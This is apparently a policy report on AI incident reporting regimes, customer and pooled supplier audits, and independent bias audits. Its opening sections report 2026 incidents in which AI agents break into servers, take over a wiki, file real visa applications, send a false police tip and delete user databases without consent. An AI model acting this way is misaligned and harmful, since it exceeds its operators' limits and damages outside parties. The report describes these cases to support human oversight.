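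The US government began building its own process for reporting AI incidents in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm quickly. The task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the procedure. NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

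*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. The task force's reporting requirement therefore seems to depend on the government's influence over developers, and it doesn't cover the hospitals, banks and retailers that use the developers' models.

The voluntary practices usefully define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event isn't a control incident, though it may be a cybersecurity incident.

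A deployer could use this definition too. If the retailer's agent found a way to pay refunds above $200 without approval, that would be a control incident even if every customer deserved the refund.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. It alerted the authorities before it knew whose models were responsible, according to IAPP, and announced the break-in on 16 July.

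OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, eight days after its agents had begun to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was.

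OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but experts disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that it probably fell under the exemption for testing before release.

The facts support both sides. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that this model was already on sale in Europe. Fischer and Presta also question whether the break-in was a serious incident, because it caused none of the four kinds of harm in the Act's definition. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches,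 but this guidance isn't binding.

California's rules were less ambiguous in practice. An official from the governor's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think one could argue that the models deceived OpenAI, and they note that the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. They think the hardest requirement to meet is a higher risk of catastrophe.

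They also object that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous the deception was, before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though one purpose of a report is to find this out.

### Other incidents in 2026

Outsiders found some of the other cases. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly to message one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers with the discovery. Independent researchers also revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

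A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). On the wiki incident, The Next Web reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't give its date, but Euractiv reports that OpenAI didn't file one. The date matters because a report that arrives only after outsiders have exposed an incident gives the regulator little warning.

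Other reports came late or went to the wrong place. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

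Anthropic disclosed several incidents itself, including Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. In October it also disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's real website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

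Neither episode injured anyone, so California's first three categories would not have applied. Hoefer considers the visa applications very similar to what the federal practices call a control incident. In the United States, the voluntary definition is therefore broader than the mandatory one.

The EU has started to use its powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

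### What these incidents suggest about deployers

All of these incidents involved models in training or testing. For the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. The incidents can't show how often agents misbehave at a hospital or retailer.

They are more informative about detection. OpenAI and Anthropic have security teams and detailed logs, yet some incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. Most deployers have fewer specialists and records, so they would probably miss similar behaviour for at least as long, especially if it harmed someone else. The retailer might never learn that its agent had filled in a form on another organisation's website.

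Deployers can notice other failures immediately. In July, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire business databases without consent. The OECD's monitor classed this as an incident because the model caused actual harm. The monitor relies on news reports, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

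None of the rules in the table required the affected businesses to report the lost databases. California's definition would not have covered them either, since no one was injured. OpenAI might have had to report them under the EU's rule for general-purpose models, depending on whether a deleted database counts as serious harm to property. Deployers are best placed to describe incidents like this, because they know what was in the database and how losing it affected them.

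### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, uses the Hugging Face case to argue for changes in both US state law and EU law. It recommends that policymakers:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use
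3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

In July, Hugging Face suspected that its intruder came from a leading AI laboratory but didn't know which one, so it couldn't call the company and ask it to stop the test. Better tracing would have helped identify the company. A reporting rule that covered internal use would have removed the argument about whether an unreleased model counts.

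The case for independent investigation is also strong. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its models had behaved, and they published their findings. But their access covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the week before OpenAI's alarm. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A regulator could have asked about both. California's legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to reduce opposition to the bill.

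Safe harbours are harder to judge, because protecting a company that reports incidents can also weaken its incentive to prevent harm. GovAI proposes trying them out first, which would let regulators see whether reports increase before offering the protection more widely.

The brief is mainly about developers of the most capable models. Its recommendations on near misses and preserving data would suit deployers too, but a law that followed the brief exactly would impose no duty on most deployers.

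### Open models and agents

Matias and Zhang (2026), who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend along the whole chain from developer to deployer. They wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act. Whether the Act covers a model depends partly on how much computing power was used to train it.

They think model size is the wrong test for agents. A model that can browse the web, control a computer and make payments may do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it has. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to another. A law limited to the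 largest models could miss such risks.

The case for requiring deployers to report is stronger for open-weight models. If a clinic runs one on its own computers, the clinic may have the only record of an incident. A rule that applies only to developers would then leave nobody with both the evidence and a duty to report.

Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting standards for describing incidents, analysing them and disclosing conflicts of interest. Without common standards, one retailer might report every wrong refund while another reports only those that led to a lawsuit.

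### Objections to wider reporting

Reporting can take time a company may need to fix the problem. Arnold and Llerena propose that when a quick report would interfere with repairs, a company could send a short notice and explain later. They also favour periodic reports for less urgent events. These proposals address the problem fairly well for large developers, but the burden on a small clinic could still be high. Latham & Watkins calls the EU's draft reporting form for high-risk systems "extensive". A one-page form for deployers would help more than a longer deadline.

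A broader duty could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, a risk for any agency as short-staffed as the FDA. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Even under wider reporting, deployers could report routine mistakes together. At an error rate of 3%, the retailer's agent gives about 1,200 wrong answers in a quarter. The retailer could report an estimated error rate and the number of conversations, and file separate reports only for events such as a deleted database or a payment that bypassed its limit. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators change the list of reportable incidents over time, since some kinds become less informative once they're well understood.

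Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help someone sue or prosecute the company. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop injured people from using the facts in court. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This protects the companies but can remove details that other users need, such as which version of a model deleted the files.

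Small deployers often can't tell why a system failed. The recruiter in Lyon can see that the system rejected certain women, but she can't inspect the model. The AI Act doesn't require her to, because the employer reports what it saw and the developer investigates the cause. A useful first report could consist of the time, the system's version, what it did, who was harmed and how often the deployer uses the system.

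This division of work fails when several AI systems contribute to one failure. Tech Policy Press criticises the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that each incident is caused by a single system. If one company's agent misreads an order and another company's agent pays for the order, each developer can truthfully report that its own product followed its instructions. The division also fails when a clinic runs an open-weight model and has no supplier to contact. An independent investigator could help in both cases, but only if the deployers had kept their logs.

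## Customer audits of suppliers

A customer audit is an inspection of a supplier by an organisation that buys from it. The recruiter in Lyon can't inspect the model that rejected the women, but her employer could have negotiated the right to send someone who can. An audit can take place before anything has gone wrong, and it requires the supplier's agreement but no new law.

### How a customer audit works

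If the hospital wants to audit the developer of its triage tool, it first needs an audit clause in the contract, because suppliers generally have no duty to open their offices to customers. The clause should settle how much notice the hospital must give, which records and staff its auditors may see, who pays, and how quickly the developer must correct any faults.

The hospital then chooses the scope of the audit. If its own records show that the tool began missing more urgent cases in June, the audit might cover how the developer changes and tests the model. During the visit, the auditors compare what the staff tell them with the developer's records. They might find that the developer replaced the model on 3 June after testing the new one only on patients under 65. They record this as a finding, and the developer has to identify the cause, correct it and provide evidence that the correction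 worked. If the developer refuses, the hospital can stop buying the tool.

An audit can uncover the reason for the extra misses, as well as information that would never appear in the hospital's own records, such as complaints from other hospitals or test results the developer never published.

But the developer knows when the auditors are coming, and the auditors see only a sample of its records. They may also check the wrong thing. A presentation on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes "programmatic" audits, which mainly review paperwork, from "performance-based" audits, which assess how a supplier designs, makes and tests its products (NRC). A programmatic audit of the triage tool would confirm that the developer has a written procedure for testing updates. In a performance-based audit, the auditors could bring 500 of the hospital's old cases and watch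 the developer run them through its next release.

The strength of a customer's threat to stop buying depends on its share of the developer's sales. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year to a developer with $100 million in annual sales, the developer would lose 0.2% of its sales by refusing. If 50 such hospitals acted together, the developer would risk losing 10%.

Acting together is also cheaper. If an audit costs $50,000, separate audits by 50 hospitals would cost $2.5 million, and the developer would have to host one almost every week. One pooled audit on behalf of all 50 would cost each hospital $2,000, even at twice the price of an ordinary audit.

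### Joint audits in the nuclear industry

US nuclear power companies have pooled their audits of suppliers for decades. Federal rules require a plant's operator to have a quality assurance programme. The operator passes the requirements on to its suppliers by contract, and they pass them on to their own suppliers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector general's *Audit of NRC’s Vendor Inspection Program* (2010). The regulator could hardly have checked every supplier itself, since the inspector general found that the office inspecting suppliers for new reactors did not know how many there were.

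In 1989 the power companies formed what is now the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation, or NUPIC. Its founders included every US nuclear utility and several foreign ones, according to NRC's *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*. A supplier needs at least five nuclear customers before NUPIC will audit it (BIC Magazine's *Conco’s division gets on NUPIC supplier approval list*). One company leads each audit and others lend staff. Larson (2022), in *Audit Team & Supplier Interface*, sets out the timetable:

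| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Usually 6 to 8 months before | The team leader agrees a date with the supplier |
| 90 days before | The leader notifies all users and asks what the audit should examine |
| 30 days before | The leader writes and distributes the plan |
| Audit week | The team starts on Monday and goes over the facts with the supplier daily |
| Up to 30 days after | The supplier receives the report |
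| Up to 40 days after | The leader submits the full report and checklist for members to read |
| Every 120 days from then on | The leader updates members on unresolved findings |
| After 365 days | The leader must justify to members why a finding is still open |

Auditors need objective evidence for each statement that a supplier complies. They classify each failure by its significance. For a "finding", the supplier has to find the cause, correct it and reply in writing, and the lead company follows up. If a finding is serious, the audit team warns the affected companies immediately. The supplier adds a lesser "deficiency" to its own list of corrections, which auditors review at the next audit.

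NUPIC also tracks suppliers between audits and grades them green, white, yellow or red. *參加核能採購議題公司(NUPIC)定期會議* (李, 2024), a Taiwan Power engineer's report, describes a members' meeting in June 2024. Eight suppliers had yellow or red grades, and the members decided to send extra audit teams to two of them. A ninth was doing so badly that NUPIC had set up a special group to deal with it.

The regulator relies on these audits as an alternative to its own inspections, and its staff sit in on a few to check that they are good enough. Morgan Lewis' *NRC to Increase Focus on Appendix B Compliance* (2023) reports that staff observed three NUPIC audits and carried out 18 supplier inspections of their own in fiscal year 2023. This work led to 16 notices of violation or nonconformance against eight suppliers.

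Ansys, one of the suppliers inspected that year, makes engineering software that simulates how equipment behaves under stress. Nuclear customers get the same program as everyone else but pay extra for a quality assurance agreement, in which Ansys agrees to meet the nuclear quality rules (Ansys, 2024).

李 reports that Ansys said the nuclear industry had audited it every three years and found no deficiencies. But in June 2023 the NRC spent five days at Ansys's offices and issued notices of violation and nonconformance (NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Ansys Corporation* (2023)). According to 李, Ansys lacked proper procedures for reporting defects to the NRC. It also had to warn customers within five days if it could not judge a defect's effects itself. Ansys replied that it sold an ordinary commercial product to which these rules didn't apply, and that it already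 notified customers of errors. It later agreed to change its procedures, and in March 2024 the NRC said it had no further questions (NRC's *Ansys Corporation Responses to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report* (2024)).

This was partly a dispute about which rules applied, so it doesn't show that the software gave wrong results. But it does show a weakness of pooled audits. When 50 customers rely on one team with one checklist, they all miss whatever that team misses, while if each sent its own auditors, one of them might notice it.

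Customer audits can also miss parts that come from someone other than the named supplier. In 2022 the NRC's inspector general reported on counterfeit parts in US reactors, including temperature sensors for detecting steam leaks and a shaft for an emergency water pump, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The inspector general warned that the NRC might be underestimating the problem, because it requires plants to report such parts only in extraordinary circumstances. Auditing a genuine manufacturer can't reveal that someone else is selling fakes under its name. A hospital would have a similar problem if the developer of its triage tool secretly switched to a cheaper model from another company.

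### European banks and their cloud suppliers

European banks run many of their systems on computers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank's contract for a critical or important service to let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect the supplier. Banks may carry out these audits jointly.

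Financial institutions were already pooling audits before the Act applied. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a non-profit association of regulated financial institutions, audits Amazon's cloud business, AWS, every year. According to AWS, the 2023 audit was the fifth, and another has since been completed for 2024. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits* explains that the members agree on the scope, the method and how to share the costs. Urbas (2021), in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*, describes how the group audited Google's cloud entirely remotely in 2020. Software is easier to audit remotely than physical equipment because much of the evidence consists of files, but the supplier can also more easily control what the auditors see.

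A second pool, formed in London in 2019, has completed its first audit of a major cloud supplier and is preparing more, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit*.

Pooled audits have not prevented large failures. In October 2025 a fault in an AWS database service disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of several British banks. The groups that run these audits do not publish their findings, so outsiders can't tell whether auditors had warned about the weakness that led to the fault.

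US banks have to negotiate more of this for themselves. A 2023 Treasury report listed insufficient transparency from cloud suppliers among six main challenges (ABA Banking Journal (2023)). Public officials and financial companies then wrote a 21-page guide to negotiating cloud contracts, with a section on audits by banks and regulators (ABA Banking Journal (2025)). The guide is voluntary, so suppliers may refuse a small bank every term in it.

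### Models that US banks buy

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate the models they buy, which means testing whether a model works and where it doesn't. Banks can do much of this without visiting the supplier. If a model predicted 200 defaults among a bank's 10,000 borrowers and 350 occurred, the bank knows the model underestimated the risk, even if it has never seen the code.

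Three federal agencies revised their guidance on this subject in April 2026. The 2011 version told banks to require evidence from suppliers about how a model was developed and whether it worked. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods. It still calls validation important, and says it is "sound practice" for a bank to understand a purchased model's design, data and performance, and then to keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

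But the guidance is limited in force and scope. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. A bank that buys an agent to talk to customers therefore has only a general reminder to choose suitable controls, rather than the detailed validation advice it would have for a credit-scoring model.

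Regulators have begun to fill this gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions that examiners may ask about AI. In November the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework covers sixteen topics, including risk from suppliers, and suggests that banks test AI more rigorously when a failure would do more damage. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) points out that the framework creates no requirements for banks. Examiners can use it to ask a bank about the AI the bank buys, but it doesn't oblige the developer to answer the bank's questions.

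Banks rarely publish their validations, so outsiders can't count how many purchased models have failed one.

### One report for every customer

Software companies save money by hiring an accounting firm to write a single report for all the customers who ask for audits. They usually share it under a confidentiality agreement. The most common kind in the United States is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports.

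A SOC 2 report always covers security. The supplier can add up to four other topics: availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report assesses whether the supplier's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is much more informative because it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the exceptions the accountants found.

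US supervisors accept that independent reviews can form part of a bank's oversight of its cloud supplier, but expect the bank to check that the supplier fixes what the reviewers find (FDIC, 2024). EU rules let banks use such reports but not rely on them alone indefinitely. A shared report saves the supplier from hosting hundreds of visits, but customers can't choose its scope, and the supplier pays the accountants. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) says financial companies still ask the same questions about cloud services in different formats, without becoming much safer.

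For an AI system, the more serious limit is that the report doesn't cover the system's answers. Suppose the triage tool's developer requires a second engineer to approve every change. The accountants pick 25 of the year's changes, find an approval for each and report no exceptions, even though all 25 could have made the tool worse at recognising heart attacks.

Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but accountants test it against the supplier's own specifications. They might confirm that each patient's record reached the model and that the rating came back unaltered, but checking whether the rating was right requires later diagnoses, which the hospital has.

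A SOC 2 report is still useful to the hospital as evidence that outsiders can't easily read patients' records or alter the model, and that the developer keeps the change log a later audit would need. But the hospital shouldn't treat the report as evidence that the tool works.

### What AI customers can demand

EU data protection law already requires AI suppliers that process personal data on a customer's behalf to let the customer audit them. This right covers how the supplier handles the data, so a hospital couldn't use it to demand the results of accuracy tests.

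A customer's right to publish test results varies by supplier. Amazon's standard cloud terms let customers test its services and publish the results if they include enough detail for others to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may test the customer's products and publish what it finds. This arrangement is reasonable for a software company, but a hospital that publishes results for a triage tool may have no product for Amazon to test.

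The US government, a much larger customer, has set its own terms. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, applies when federal agencies buy large language models. New contracts must require that a model answer factual questions truthfully and not favour an ideology. The Department of Energy has turned the memo into mandatory purchasing rules for its own staff (Department of Energy (2026)).

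Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents and can ask for more, including benchmark scores and the results of tests for bias, honesty or accuracy, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). They should not demand sensitive technical data such as a model's trained parameters, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

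Under the memo, agencies should specify which transparency terms are conditions for payment, and a supplier that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Because those terms affect payment, a supplier that knowingly submitted false test results might also be liable under the False Claims Act.

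But the agencies mostly receive what suppliers say about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A developer could meet the memo's requirements with a model that does well on general questions but that no one has tested on the agency's own work. The requirements expire in December 2027 unless the government renews them.

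### Who could audit a frontier developer

A single hospital has almost no chance of auditing a company like OpenAI or Google. It probably has no contract with the company, because it buys the triage tool from a smaller developer that pays to use the underlying model. The nuclear industry's chain of contracts offers a partial solution. Fox Rothschild advises government contractors to write the government's demands into their own contracts with AI developers, and the triage tool's developer could do the same with its hospitals' demands. The developer's success would depend on how much it spends on the model and how easily it could switch to another.

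Cloud companies that resell AI models have more influence over developers than hospitals do. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in developers whose models they sell, so they would be poor representatives for hospitals that want to know about a model's faults.

A government can insist on more because it is a large customer and can change the law, but it may choose not to. The federal memo, for example, calls for documents where the NRC would send inspectors.

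Large banks are probably the private customers best placed to audit their suppliers, because they already run pooled audits and have a supervisor's backing. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, European supervisors can also inspect suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the main cloud suppliers but no company whose main business is developing AI models. If banks come to depend on a few AI developers, supervisors could add them to the list.

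Hospitals could form a similar group, but they would have to adapt the nuclear timetable. The nuclear industry has adopted a 36-month interval between audits (NEI's *Minimize NUPIC Vendor Audit Frequency*). If a developer replaces its model every four months, a visit every three years would examine one model in nine. The hospitals would therefore need terms that also work between visits:

1. The developer gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model.
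2. Hospitals may run the new version on their own past cases before it replaces the old one.
3. The developer tells all customers about a serious fault within five days of confirming it.
4. An expert team audits the developer once a year on behalf of every hospital that wants to join.
5. Hospitals may publish their own results and a summary of the audit.

The developer of a popular tool might accept the first four, since one annual audit is less trouble than 50, but the fifth is harder to obtain.

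### Confidential findings

The main objection to customer audits is that they help only the customers. Suppliers open their records partly because the auditors promise confidentiality. NUPIC's reports go to its members, so a patient, a journalist or a hospital outside such a group would learn nothing. Secrecy can even make outsiders worse off, because if well-informed customers all leave a bad supplier quietly, it will look for new ones who know less.

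A pooled audit reduces this problem because all members pay for it in advance and all get the result, including those that could never have afforded an audit on their own. A hospital that discovers a fault therefore doesn't have to pay alone for a report that also benefits its rivals. However, the public still sees the result only if someone is willing to publish it.

The nuclear industry shows that some publication is possible. NRC staff write reports on the NUPIC audits they observe, and the NRC lists these reports on its website. The NRC also publishes its own inspection reports, so outsiders can read about Ansys. 李's report, which names the three suppliers with the most serious problems, is public because Taiwan's government posts its employees' accounts of official trips abroad. Suppliers have continued to host NUPIC's audits.

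Publishing the full audit would be a mistake, because auditors might soften a finding if they knew that a patient's lawyer would read it, and a detailed description of a security fault could help an attacker. A one-page summary avoids most of these problems. It could give the audit's dates and scope, the version audited, the number of findings at each level of severity and how many remain open. A reader could then see that auditors had examined how the triage tool's developer tests updates, and that two serious findings were still open after a year.

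Before the audit begins, the hospitals and the developer would have to agree to publish the summary. If the developer can decide after seeing the findings, it will probably publish only the good ones.

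## Independent checks on what deployers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, and it makes the deployer responsible for them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain AI tools to hire or promote people have had to hire an independent auditor each year and post a summary of the results on their websites, even if the results are unflattering. They must also tell candidates that they use the tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

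### The impact ratio

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. The main figure is

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

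Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, but has also given rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of all candidates, which can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 4%/16%, or 0.25.

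### Few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers with the same tool can have different duties. Some employers may not have used such tools at all, and others may have audited a tool and kept the result private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

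Employers with bad results have a financial reason not to publish them. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 in fines, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. Either most of the tools treated groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse ratios didn't publish them.

### What the audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

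The city kept no public collection of audits. Some employers erased their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' result, because each audit contains many ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. In several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those included.

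To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had:

lowest rate = s/(a + x)

highest rate = (s + x)/(a + x)

Here a is the number of applicants known to be in the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. In the example with 100 women, of whom the tool advanced 40, suppose there were also 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.

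In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. The test is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Readers also often couldn't tell whose applicants an audit described. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools supplied by HireVue that seem to contain results from the same analysis. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide an employer whose unusually high passing score excludes most of one group.

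The law allows auditors to use test data where there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Because random scores favour no one, such an audit will tend to look good however the tool treats real people.

One auditor gave tools a "passed" grade on various standards, even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor was hired by the employers that needed its approval. It may have been lenient, or the employers may have published only the good results.

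### How New York City checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office then reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's report on the Comptroller's December 2025 audit. The Comptroller's office called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

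Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The Comptroller's office did not prove that any company had broken the law. Still, its review differed so much from the city's that a reader couldn't take the city's approval as a sign that an audit was sound.

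The city hadn't used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted its technology office. It also relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to complain about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place and told one caller to complain to the employer.

The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the city was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and was not looking for those that had published nothing. It has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violators without a complaint, citing limited resources. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though its complaint system would have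 been unlikely to produce any.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, provides strong evidence on how to make auditors more honest. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors, as New York's employers do.

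The auditors, the factories and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their experiment included all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules, which had four parts:

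1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

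Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a plant would seem to comply without standing out:

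| Share of dust and soot readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

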